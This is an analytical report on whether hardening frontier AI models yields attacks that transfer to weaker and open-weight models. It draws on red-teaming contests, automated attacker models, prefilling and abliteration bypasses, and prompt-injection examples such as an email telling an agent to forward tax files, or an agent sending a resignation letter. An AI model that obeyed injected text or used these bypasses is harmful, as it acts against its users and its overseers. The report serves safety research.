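# Does Hardening Frontier AI Models Produce Better Attacks on Open-Weight Models?

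## What hardening is, what it leaves behind, and what the question asks

Companies that build large language models give them safeguards meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous requests or following instructions that strangers slip into its input. Hardening makes a model, or the system around it, more resistant to attacks on those safeguards. The developers of the strongest models do a great deal of hardening, much of it by attacking their own products to find weaknesses. Each successful attack shows the developer what to fix, but it also leaves a record of a working attack that may also work on other companies' models, many of which are less well defended. This raises the question of whether hardening the strongest models harms weaker ones, especially those that anyone can download.

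### Two kinds of attack

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. The attacker is the user, who might, for example, reword a request for malware or present it as part of a story until the model writes the code.

In an indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim. A third party hides instructions in an email, file or web page for an AI agent (a model that can use tools and act on a user's behalf) to read. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives the example of an email with instructions to forward the user's tax documents to a stranger. When the user asks for a summary of unread mail, the agent opens this email with the rest and may follow the instructions. In a demonstration with OpenAI's browser agent, the user wanted an out-of-office reply, but the agent instead sent the chief executive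 a letter of resignation.

Jailbreaking and prompt injection differ in who controls the model. A jailbreaker who has downloaded a model controls it completely and may have ways past its safeguards other than a clever prompt. Someone who plants an injection controls only a piece of text, while the victim chooses and runs the model. The same discovery can therefore be worthless to the jailbreaker but valuable to the person planting the injection.

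### How developers harden a model

A model first learns to predict text by training on a vast body of documents. Its developer then turns it into an assistant in a stage called post-training, which includes safety training. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes the two main forms of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good behaviour supplied by the developer. In reinforcement learning, the model responds to malicious prompts and is rewarded for safe responses. To defend against injections, developers also teach the model to prioritise the developer's and the user's instructions over any that appear in a web page or a file.

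Developers can place safety classifiers around the model, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests or answers. Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow. The rules permit college chemistry homework, for instance, but not the synthesis of the most tightly restricted chemicals. The first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Because classifiers are separate from the model, a developer can strengthen or relax them without retraining it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two as the same weights with different safeguards, stricter for the public and looser for vetted organisations. Developers can also monitor past conversations and limit who gets access.

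Red-teaming, which means attacking a system on its developer's behalf, guides all of this. Staff do some of it. Anthropic also hires crowd workers for adversarial testing and brings in outside specialists, some of whom test versions without harmlessness training. SC World reported that a public bounty on Claude Fable 5 drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. It yielded two jailbreaks for specific tasks but no universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that works across a wide range of harmful requests. The security company Gray Swan put up $300,000 in prizes for a contest in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Several developers may pay for one such event together. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists Reflection among the co-sponsors of a three-week bounty on indirect prompt injection.

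People are slow, however, and training needs attacks in bulk. Developers have therefore begun to train models whose only job is to attack.

### The hardening cycle

*PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on prompt injection, calls it common practice to run an automated red-teamer against a model to find injections that work, then train the model on those injections until it ignores them. OpenAI did this for its Atlas browser agent in 2025. Its attacker model drafted an injection, tried it in a simulator, read the target's full reasoning (which outsiders cannot see) and revised the draft. When the attacker model found a new class of attack, OpenAI trained an updated agent against it, adjusted the monitoring and other safeguards, and shipped the result to users. OpenAI also feeds techniques it sees real attackers use into the same loop.

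GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, takes the idea furthest. It began as a copy of GPT-5.5, and its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning behind one of the company's recent production models. Attacker and defenders learned together, in rounds:

1. The system picks a realistic task, such as a web search or a coding job, and a goal for the attacker, such as getting private data out.
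2. GPT-Red may alter one thing that the defender will read, for instance a search result or an email. It can test drafts on the defender before it submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that a real outsider could not have carried out.
4. The defender carries on with its task, with the attack in place.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works. The defender earns one if it resists and still finishes the task. Both models then update.

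Wallace and colleagues found that as the defender learned to resist each strategy, the attacker moved on to another. Simple tricks appeared early in training and more elaborate ones only later. One elaborate trick imitates the target's private reasoning, so that the target treats the attacker's text as its own. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that attacks of this class succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had trained on GPT-Red's output.

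Outsiders can also start a round of hardening. After researchers at Amazon reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards, a new classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

### What the cycle leaves behind

An attack artefact is anything reusable that remains after the attack work is done. Artefacts differ in how broadly they apply beyond the case that produced them and in how many people have them.

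| Artefact | What it allows | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Repeating one attack | The finder, and the developer if the finder reports it |
| Template | Repeating an attack with a new request or target slotted in | The same people, and the public once someone posts it |
| Strategy | Writing new prompts from an idea that fits in a sentence | Anyone who has heard of it |
| Dataset | Training or testing models on thousands of attacks | Developers, contest organisers, government institutes |
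| Search program | Generating and testing variants automatically | Often the public, since academics release their code |
| Trained attacker model | Producing fresh attacks on demand for new targets | The developer that trained it |

Academic researchers share their attacks most openly. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, compares 34 attack methods, 28 of which have open-source code. Contest organisers are more selective about what they share and with whom. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition held in late 2025. The organisers gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, gave the British and American government AI institutes everything, and published a test kit with 95 attacks that had failed on every closed model. Developers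 share the least of their own material. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal and separate from the models it deploys so that nobody else can use what GPT-Red has learned.

Secrecy protects model weights better than it protects ideas. Wallace and colleagues note that another research group found the false-reasoning attack independently at about the same time. Some artefacts also begin outside any developer's control. In June 2026 a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of what they presented as a bypass of Fable 5, obtained with several AI agents working together. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the safety systems, but whether or not it did, Pliny had the method from the start.

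### Open-weight and closed models

A model's weights are the numbers set by training. Claude, GPT and Gemini are closed models, which people can use only through a service. The developer can monitor that service for misuse, quickly add a classifier, or replace the model. DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen are families of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run or change a copy. The developer can release a better version later but cannot recall the old one, and a classifier protects a copy only if the person running it installs one.

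Open weights also give an attacker more information. Xu and colleagues distinguish attackers who can only send inputs and read outputs from those who can see the model's internal values and use them to calculate which changes to a prompt will bring the model closer to compliance.

Closed models are not always robust, though. The research organisation FAR.AI measured the cost of reliably jailbreaking four closed models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 each cost less than $300 to jailbreak, while the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood the test. An attack that transfers from a hardened model to a weaker one may therefore work as easily on another company's closed model as on an open-weight one.

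### Measuring attacks and their transfer

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose red-teamers attack a well-hardened model, A, 100 times in each of 10 scenarios, and 20 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, spread across four scenarios. The success rate is 2% if one counts attempts, as Dziemian and colleagues do, and 40% if one counts scenarios with at least one success, as Wallace and colleagues do in some of their experiments. Both figures are valid, but they are not comparable because they count different things.

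An attack transfers when it works on a model other than the one it was found on. Suppose that twelve of the twenty attacks that succeeded on model A, the source model, also work on a weaker target model, B. The rate of downward transfer is then 60%. Suppose also that red-teamers who attacked B directly succeeded in 200 of 1,000 attempts, and that 10 of those 200 successful attacks also work on A. The rate of upward transfer is then 5%.

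The 60% is not comparable with B's own success rate of 20%, because the twenty attacks from A were chosen for having already succeeded, whereas B's 1,000 attempts include all the failures. A fairer test reruns B's own 200 successful attacks on B. Not all will work again, since models vary from one run to the next, and Xu and colleagues warn that an attack with a high success rate may fail to reproduce. If 120 of them do work again, B's own attacks also score 60%, and the attacks from the hardened model have shown no advantage.

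Results on whether attacks transfer between models can be mixed even within one company. When Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on other GPT-5 models, the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier ones. But when an early version of the attacker trained against nine different defenders, it tailored its attacks to each, and many did not work on the other eight.

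### Four links

For hardening to harm open-weight models, four things must all be true:

1. Hardening closed models causes people or machines to make stronger attacks.
2. Those attacks work on weaker models.
3. They reach people who would misuse them.
4. They achieve something there that easier means would not.

This report compares the actual world with one in which developers had hardened the closed models less. That world would still have attackers and AI progress. OpenAI expects its automated attackers to improve because the underlying models get better at reasoning and planning, and hardening does not cause that improvement. But nobody would have devoted a large training run to GPT-Red if the old attacks had still worked and OpenAI had been content to leave them working.

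Hardening can lead to stronger attacks by two routes. A developer's own red team may find an attack, which can then hurt people only if it leaks or someone else rediscovers it. Or an outsider may find one because a tougher model took more effort to break. Whether that attack reaches a misuser depends on what the outsider does with it.

The last link concerns what the attack adds. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity, published in July 2026, includes a similar test. It would score a jailbreak partly on how easily an attacker could obtain the technique, and partly on how far it takes the attacker beyond tools already available. In one example, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it scores zero today because every scanner detects it.

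An attacker's existing options against an open-weight model depend on the kind of attack. A jailbreaker has the weights and can alter their own copy, so a prompt that took months to find on a closed model is useful only if it works better than altering the copy and unlocks an ability the weaker open-weight model has. Someone planting an injection cannot alter the victim's copy. Their alternative is a simpler injection, which may already work well enough against a poorly defended model.

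## Three answers and the case for each

Research on attacks points to three answers to whether hardening frontier models harms weaker ones. On the inheritance view, the attacks that beat a well-hardened model exploit weaknesses common to all models, so they also endanger weaker models. On the baseline view, such attacks add little harm, because anyone who wants to misuse an open-weight model already has easier ways to do it. On the shared-defence view, the same attacks are also the best material for defending weaker models, and the harm comes from not sharing them. The researchers whose work supports these views mostly studied narrower questions, such as how attacks transfer or how people report flaws, so each case depends on at least one inference that is not in its sources.

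### Weaker models inherit the danger

The inheritance view rests on four premises:

1. Each model has its own gaps in safety training, but all models also share weaknesses that come from how they learn to follow instructions and continue text.
2. Hardening closes a model's own gaps first, so an attack that still works on a hardened model probably exploits a shared weakness.
3. A weaker model has the same shared weakness and less training to cover it.
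4. Hardening leads people or machines to find attacks of this kind, and some of those attacks reach people who would misuse them.

If all four are true, each round of hardening on the strongest models leaves attackers a little better equipped against the rest.

The prompt-injection contest run by Dziemian and colleagues offers the best support for the first three premises. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the contest, succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models, while none of the sampled attacks that had worked on the open-weight Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus. The organisers tentatively suggest that attacks that beat a well-trained model exploit "more fundamental vulnerabilities" in how models follow instructions, while simpler tricks are often enough against a vulnerable one. They also found a template that worked on nine models with only small changes,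 and they suspect a weakness in something the major models share, such as their instruction-following training. They caution that contestants could adapt what worked on one model for another, which may make attacks look more transferable than they are.

Xu and colleagues take a similar position, based on jailbreak experiments. For three of the 13 attack methods they tested, prompts built against one model succeeded more often, on average, on a second model than on the first. They think this is probably because the first model was more capable or more safety-aware. A prompt written to get past a strict model may fail on it but work on a laxer one, so an attacker can benefit from practising on a hardened model without ever breaking it. They conclude that once adversaries can use advanced models, weaker models without comparable safeguards face "elevated transfer risks".

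That warning is about access to advanced models and does not single out hardening. "More capable" and "more safety-aware" are also different causes. If capability explains the effect, ordinary AI progress would endanger weaker models even if developers did no hardening. Hardening is responsible only if safety-awareness explains the effect, and Xu and colleagues do not separate the two causes.

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found that transfer depends on how strongly a jailbreak works on the source model and how similarly the two models represent text internally. They attribute the success of jailbreaks partly to a flaw in those representations, and not only to safety training that failed to cover unusual inputs. This gives the inheritance view only limited support, since a weaker model that represents text differently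 might resist the same attacks. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) adds to the doubt, because it found that only 4.7% of 3,212 prompts worked reliably on all twelve models compared. A defender of the inheritance view can reply that a few attacks that work on many models are enough to cause harm.

Open-weight models are most at risk because nobody can repair the copies that people have already downloaded. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) write in *Security Stress Test* that a ready-made bypass for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, "enables widespread misuse indefinitely" once someone shares it. An attack could therefore stop working on the closed model where someone found it but remain useful against open-weight copies for as long as anyone runs them.

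None of these researchers defends the fourth premise. Dziemian and colleagues offered prizes for attacks on existing models, and they do not claim that hardening produced those attacks. The conclusion that hardening does harm because these attacks transfer is an inference from their work.

No one appears to have argued publicly that developers should slow the hardening of closed models for the sake of weaker ones. The researchers who supply the evidence want more defence. Dziemian and colleagues call for safeguards in the systems around a model, such as limits on what an agent may do, and Xu and colleagues recommend continuous red-teaming. The nearest argument for restraint is an April 2025 post on ICLR Blogposts, the blog of a machine-learning conference, which advised researchers to avoid working on new jailbreaks by default. Its reason was that most new jailbreaks uncover no new vulnerability,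 not that they endanger other models. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends controls on what testers publish, especially about attacks that transfer or that work on open-weight models. Those controls would not restrict the testing itself.

Anyone arguing for slowing down would also have to show that the harm hardening does to weaker models outweighs the public benefit of having the most capable models well defended.

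### Attackers already have easier means

The baseline view starts from the principle behind Anthropic's draft severity scale, that a jailbreak's harm depends on how much it adds to what attackers can already do. A jailbreak that adds nothing gets the lowest rating, no matter how many tasks it works on or how easy it is to use. By the same reasoning, Anthropic wants to stop Claude Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find, but sees a benefit in letting it find and fix flaws that many models can already find.

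Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, uses a similar test for its releases. When it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow*, 2026).

The next premise is that people who want to misuse an open-weight model can already do so easily. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) explains that closed models typically rely on defences outside the model, whereas open-weight models depend mainly on safeguards trained into them. Anyone running an open-weight model can write the opening of its answer and let the model continue, a technique called prefilling. *A few lines of text bypass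 Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that prefilling raised the model's rate of harmful compliance from 0.3% to as much as 99.4%.

Some defences for open-weight models are designed to survive an attacker who retrains the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) got past two of these without any retraining. They used prefilling and abliteration (an edit to the weights that removes the model's internal signal for refusing). They argue that the defences teach a model to refuse but leave in place the harmful knowledge it picked up in its initial training, so an attacker only has to stop it refusing. The conference version of the paper, *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, concludes that current defences "have not moved beyond shallow alignment".

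Some harmful requests succeed without an attack. A British and American government evaluation, published by the US standards agency NIST, found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, an earlier model, allowed it to help develop cyber exploits. But Kimi K3 performed well below the most recent frontier models on such work, and a jailbreak cannot give a model an ability it lacks.

Together, these premises imply that a jailbreak carried over from a hardened closed model gives the holder of an open-weight model very little. This is again an inference. Kuo and colleagues studied defences for open-weight models but did not examine how hardening other models affects them, and Anthropic designed its scale to rate individual cyber jailbreaks.

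How far the inference holds depends on who the attacker is. *Sockpuppetting* (2026), a paper on jailbreaking open-weight models with few resources, defends publication by arguing that skilled, motivated attackers already have plenty of documented methods. It therefore predicts that the work will matter mostly to attackers "with limited resources and understanding of LLMs". This is a baseline argument, but it implies that a ready-made attack can help beginners even when it doesn't help experts.

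The severity scale can account for the same concern. According to IT Brief New Zealand's summary, a jailbreak can also count as severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources that a harmful task requires. Anthropic may also raise a rating when a jailbreak has no near-term mitigation, which is true of many attacks on weights already released.

The baseline view is weaker for prompt injection, where the attacker can use neither abliteration nor prefilling. The strongest evidence for the inheritance view comes from injections and the strongest for the baseline view from jailbreaks, so each view could be right about one kind of attack.

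### The harm comes from failing to pass attacks on

The case for the shared-defence view begins with attackers' freedom to choose a target. FAR.AI argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that someone refused by one model will probably try several others. The security of all the models therefore depends greatly on the weakest frontier models within reach. Hardening one model does limited good if attackers can get the same help from another.

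Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) add in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that a company can usually fix a jailbreak once it learns of it, and that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. On this view, a successful attack is at least as useful to a defender who learns of it as to an attacker.

Defenders often don't share the jailbreaks they learn about. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but both require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether a participant may warn a second company whose model has the same flaw, so the agreements obstruct warnings about jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. The agreements also don't reliably keep jailbreaks from the public,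 including attackers, because many jailbreakers choose to publish on social media instead of signing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to share jailbreak data and defences routinely, eventually through an independent clearing house.

FAR.AI's tests of four closed models give some reason to expect that sharing would work. Every weakness the testers found belonged to a known class of attack that other developers already defended against in their own products. Dziemian and colleagues, whose contest best supports the inheritance view, also put the shared-defence view into practice by giving the participating developers attacks on open-weight models as well as on the developers' own.

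The argument so far is about closed models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave focus on companies that can change a model after release, and FAR.AI's leaderboard tests covered no open-weight models. Extending the argument to open weights assumes that developers of open-weight models act on what they learn and that people running older copies install the fix. There is evidence against the first assumption. One jailbreak that Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine used on DeepSeek-V4-Pro had circulated on social media since the time of the model's predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it still worked unchanged.

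### Where the views part

The three views agree on a lot. For example, all of them are compatible with the finding in *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) that open-weight models are 15 times easier to attack than closed systems. They disagree on four points.

1. **Downward transfer.** The inheritance view requires attacks found on robust models to work on weaker ones, and to work better than attacks found on the weaker models themselves. The shared-defence view needs some transfer too, since an attack that works on only one model gives other developers nothing to fix. The baseline view can accept any amount of transfer, because it turns on what a transferred attack adds.

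2. **Causation and leakage.** The inheritance view also requires that hardening brings stronger attacks into existence and that attackers get hold of them. Davies, of the UK AI Security Institute, stresses that attackers and defenders evolve together, which fits the first of these claims without showing how much of attackers' progress is due to hardening. As for leakage, *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a blog post from July 2026, uses a simple mathematical model to argue that attackers may save their best jailbreaks for more capable models. Using a jailbreak makes it easier for a company to discover and block. That reason for holding back largely disappears for someone running a private copy of an open-weight model, where no company is watching, but such a copy may also be a less valuable target.

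3. **Added harm.** Holders of the baseline view compare a transferred attack with the best alternative an attacker already has. For an expert with the weights, that may be abliteration. A beginner may have nothing better than a prompt someone else has posted, and a person planting an injection can use only text. The inheritance view is most plausible where the alternatives are poor.

4. **Whether fixes can travel too.** The shared-defence view depends on defences spreading about as well as attacks do. Google doubts that jailbreaks have quick fixes even within one company: Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote its position that they require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and they disagree. Xu and colleagues note that defences which retrain a model must be repeated, at considerable expense, for every model. A filter placed around a model can often move to another one unchanged, though people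 running open-weight copies need not install it.

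## Whether attacks that beat robust models work better on weaker ones

The inheritance view is right only if attacks that beat a robust model also work on weaker ones, and work better there than attacks found on the weaker models themselves. The 44–81% transfer rate from Gray Swan's late-2025 competition is good evidence for the first claim but much weaker evidence for the second. Most of the pattern around that rate could appear even if hardening had no effect on the attacks people write.

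### How the competition worked

For three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models from nine developers with prompt injections. Dziemian and colleagues built 41 scenarios for the competition: 18 for agents that use tools such as email or a smart-home controller, 15 for coding agents, and 8 for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Each scenario starts partway through an ordinary task, when the agent is about to read something that an outsider could have written. In one, a user has asked the agent to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox. The attacker wins if the agent marks a message about a critical deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary.

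An injection counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it. In most scenarios, a program checked the agent's actions and a language model scored the reply. Entrants saw the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, which made their job easier than a real attacker's, but they got only one injection per conversation and could not follow up. Most of the models ran with reasoning turned off. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off any extra filters, so the results apply to the models alone and not to the products built on them.

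After removing exact duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes. Entrants broke every model at least once, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two smaller Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, had success rates of 1.0% and 1.3%. These gaps probably reflect differences between the models rather than in the attention each one got, because entrants saw every model under a random name and most models had between 130 and 160 attackers.

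Entrants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios in the main results, but Opus in only 13. The organisers left out four other scenarios from a pilot round.

Developers have since replaced most of these models, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* lists five more rounds of the competition between early 2026 and August.

### The transfer matrix

To measure transfer, the organisers took up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and ran each once on every model. They also added Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 that does not reason before it answers, neither of which had been in the contest. Four of the models cannot read images, so they received only the 2,449 attacks that did not involve a computer screen.

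The outcome is a grid with a row for each source model and a column for each target. These rows show the pattern:

| Source of the attacks | Attacks rerun | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Over 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 109, 163 and 182 | 1–5% | Over 10% on every one |
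| Qwen3 VL | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that beat Opus transferred well to other models, but attacks that beat those models rarely worked on Opus. Only the attacks from Sonnet succeeded on Opus more than 10% of the time, and the 0% for Qwen3 VL means at most one success in 276 attempts.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped analyse the data, wrote in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that attacks on more robust models were particularly likely to transfer to less robust ones, "but not the other way around". That is slightly too strong, given Sonnet's row. Dziemian (2026) went further in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, writing that an attacker who cracks the most robust model can probably "crack everything". This is an exaggeration for a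 single attack, which at 44% would fail more often than it worked. The claim is more accurate if the attacker has several attacks. Three attacks that each had an independent 44% chance would succeed at least once about 82% of the time.

The matrix also helps show whether attacks transfer from a source model because it is capable or because it is well trained in safety, which Xu and colleagues' jailbreak experiments left open. Dziemian and colleagues report that attacks from the most vulnerable models worked mainly on other vulnerable models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest model in the contest to break but also among the most capable, so its attacks should have transferred well if capability were the cause. Across all the models, scores on a graduate-level science test correlated only weakly with attack success (−0.31, which could easily be chance with so few models). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi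 K2 both scored around 85% on that test, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. These results favour safety training over capability as the explanation, at least for injections.

### What the matrix shows about open-weight models

Five of the targets in the rerun were open-weight: Qwen3 VL, DeepSeek V3.1, both versions of Kimi K2, and SecAlign 70B, a Meta model trained specifically to resist injections. Of all the attacks each model faced, 53% succeeded against Qwen3 VL, 35% against Kimi K2, and 30% against Kimi K2's reasoning version, compared with 2.5% against Opus. Some closed models did about as badly as the open-weight ones. Attacks succeeded 51% of the time against Amazon's Nova 1 Premier and 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, though only 16% against the newer Gemini 3 Pro.

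Attacks from Opus succeeded on the five models at rates from 44% to 81%. No whole number of successes out of 44 rounds to either figure, so both probably come from the four models without image support, which faced fewer than 44 of Opus's attacks. All four are open-weight, so the most and least resistant of the five models to Opus's attacks were probably both open-weight.

For the two versions of Kimi K2, the bottom of the range is 44%, well above the average attack's 30% on the reasoning version and 35% on the other. For Qwen3 VL, the average of 53% falls inside the range, so attacks from Opus may have been no better than the rest.

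An average over all sources is easy to beat because it includes attacks written for quite different models. A fairer benchmark is how often the attacks that had already broken Qwen3 VL worked on it again. Dziemian and colleagues report that this rate was similar to those of the Claude and GPT models, which were 50% or higher, so 44–81% is no clear improvement. An attacker with a known, weak target would have gained little or nothing from practising on Opus.

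Developing attacks against Opus would help an attacker who does not know the target, such as someone who plants an injection on a public web page and cannot tell which agents will read it. These attacks had a fair chance of working on every model tested. Attacks developed against Qwen3 VL almost never worked on the best-defended models and worked 25–64% of the time on the more vulnerable ones.

### How firm the figures are

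Forty-four attacks is a small sample. For a true success rate near 50%, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 44), or about 15 points, and it is wider for the four models that faced fewer attacks. This understates the uncertainty, because the formula assumes the attacks are independent. The organisers removed only exact copies, so two versions of a prompt that differ by one word still count as separate attacks. The top 50 entrants also accounted for about 88% of all activity, so the 44 attacks could easily contain only a dozen or so distinct ideas. Each attack also got only one try per model, though results vary from run to run.

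A larger problem is that the label "source model" may be misleading, because entrants could adapt attacks from one model for another. Suppose someone finds a template that works on Kimi K2 and refines it until it also works on Opus. The rerun would count the refined version as an Opus attack that transfers to Kimi K2, even though the template was first developed on Kimi K2. There are signs that entrants did reuse templates this way. In four of the five clusters of near-identical attacks that worked across several models, every attack came from a single entrant. The success counts for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 also jumped at about the time such templates appeared.

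Opus fell in 13 of 37 scenarios, and if those were the easy ones, the attacks that beat it could succeed more often on weaker models without being better than other attacks from the same scenarios. Suppose a weak model falls to 70% of attacks in easy scenarios and 30% in hard ones, whichever model the attacks first beat. Attacks that beat other weak models, drawn equally from both kinds of scenario, would succeed on it 50% of the time. Attacks that beat Opus, drawn only from the easy kind, would succeed 70% of the time. The attacks that beat Opus probably also came from an unusual mix of scenario types. Opus fell more often in computer-screen scenarios (1.1%) than in tool-use ones (0.6%), whereas across all models the tool-use scenarios were easier to break (4.8% against 3.1%).

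Comparing attacks within each scenario would remove this problem, and the published totals allow a rough comparison for upward transfer. If Qwen3 VL's 276 attacks were spread evenly across scenarios, nearly 90 of them came from the 13 scenarios in which Opus could be broken. At most one of those worked on Opus, whereas at least half of Opus's own attacks worked on Opus again. The attacks that beat Opus were therefore different from most of those that beat Qwen3 VL. Easy scenarios may explain some of the downward transfer, but they do not explain why attacks from weak models failed on Opus.

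### How selection alone could produce the asymmetry

That difference may have nothing to do with how hardening affects attackers. As an illustration, suppose that attacks differ only in strength, and that an attack succeeds whenever its strength exceeds the target model's threshold. Entrants try the same 1,000 attacks on two models, whose thresholds match the most and least robust models in the competition.

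- The weaker model has a success rate of 8.5%, so 85 attacks break it.
- The stronger model has a success rate of 0.5%, so 5 attacks break it. These are the five strongest of the 1,000, so they are also among the 85.
- Downward transfer is therefore 5 out of 5, or 100%.
- Upward transfer is 5 out of 85, or about 6%.

This steep asymmetry comes entirely from sorting. If the developer hardens the stronger model until only two of the 1,000 attacks get through, downward transfer stays at 100% and upward transfer drops to about 2%. The asymmetry grows even though attackers have the same 1,000 attacks as before.

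In this toy example, an attacker can use a hardened model to find the strongest attacks. This helps against a third model of middling robustness. If 20 of the 1,000 attacks break that third model, then only 20 of the 85 that break the weakest model work on it, while all five that break the hardened model do. It doesn't help against the weakest model, because all 85 already work there.

Researchers studying image classifiers ran into the same problem some years ago. Attackers fool these systems by making small changes to a picture, and the size of the change, called distortion, is easy to measure. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (2023) points out that an attack built on a robust classifier changes the picture more than a weak classifier requires, so it succeeds on the weak one by overshooting. The success rate alone doesn't show this. The paper proposes measuring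 how much distortion a transferred attack needs and comparing that with the distortion needed by an attack made directly on the target. Prompts have no obvious equivalent of distortion, so overshooting is harder to detect in language models.

The toy model fits some of the real data well. Since attacks often fail on a second try even against the model they first broke, 44–81% is about as close to 100% as anyone could expect. The toy model is also consistent with Angell and colleagues' finding that a jailbreak's strength on its source model helps predict transfer.

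The same arithmetic fits upward transfer less well. It predicts that attacks from Haiku 4.5 should work on Opus 0.5/1.3, or 38%, of the time. Halving that to allow for unreliable reruns gives 19%, but the actual figure was no more than 10%. Part of the gap comes from the organisers' sampling. They took up to nine attacks from every scenario, which gave a lot of weight to scenarios where nobody broke Opus. Models also seem to be vulnerable to different kinds of attack. Dziemian and colleagues found that GPT and Claude models were more susceptible to fake syntax, such as forged markers for the end of a message, while the open-weight models were more susceptible to strategies that did not rank near the top overall.

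So whether an attack works on other models probably depends on its general strength and on how well it suits each model. Both could be true even if hardening hasn't produced better attacks. Successes against each model in the competition, including Opus, accumulated at a roughly constant rate, which is weak evidence that it hasn't. If attacking Opus had taught entrants to write stronger attacks, the rate of successes against it should have risen. But three weeks is a short time, and the scenarios changed between rounds.

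A cleaner experiment would take two versions of one model, harden only one, have equally skilled people attack both for the same time, and try the resulting attacks on a third, weaker model. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) comes close for image classifiers. It compares attacks made on ordinary classifiers with attacks made on classifiers hardened by adversarial training (training on attacks), and its subtitle describes robust models as becoming "better attackers". But the targets in that comparison were all adversarially trained too, so it doesn't test whether attacks from robust models do extra damage to weak ones.

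### An earlier competition

Gray Swan had already seen the asymmetry once. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest held in March and April 2025, in which nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models across 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. The contest covered both injections and attacks the user typed into the chat. The organisers then built a benchmark of 4,700 successful attacks, with up to five for each pairing of model and scenario, and also tested how well attacks written for one model worked on the others.

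Attacks that worked on more robust models again tended to work on less robust ones. Attacks found on o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet transferred best, and o3-mini and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B were among the easiest targets. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou said that 15–50% of attacks work across models. Zou and colleagues suggest using transfer as a measure of an attack's strength, which is close to the reasoning behind the toy model.

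In this contest's matrix, the highest success rates came from attacks rerun on the models they were written for. An attacker targeting a particular weak model was therefore generally better off with attacks made for that model than with attacks made for a stronger one, contrary to the inheritance view.

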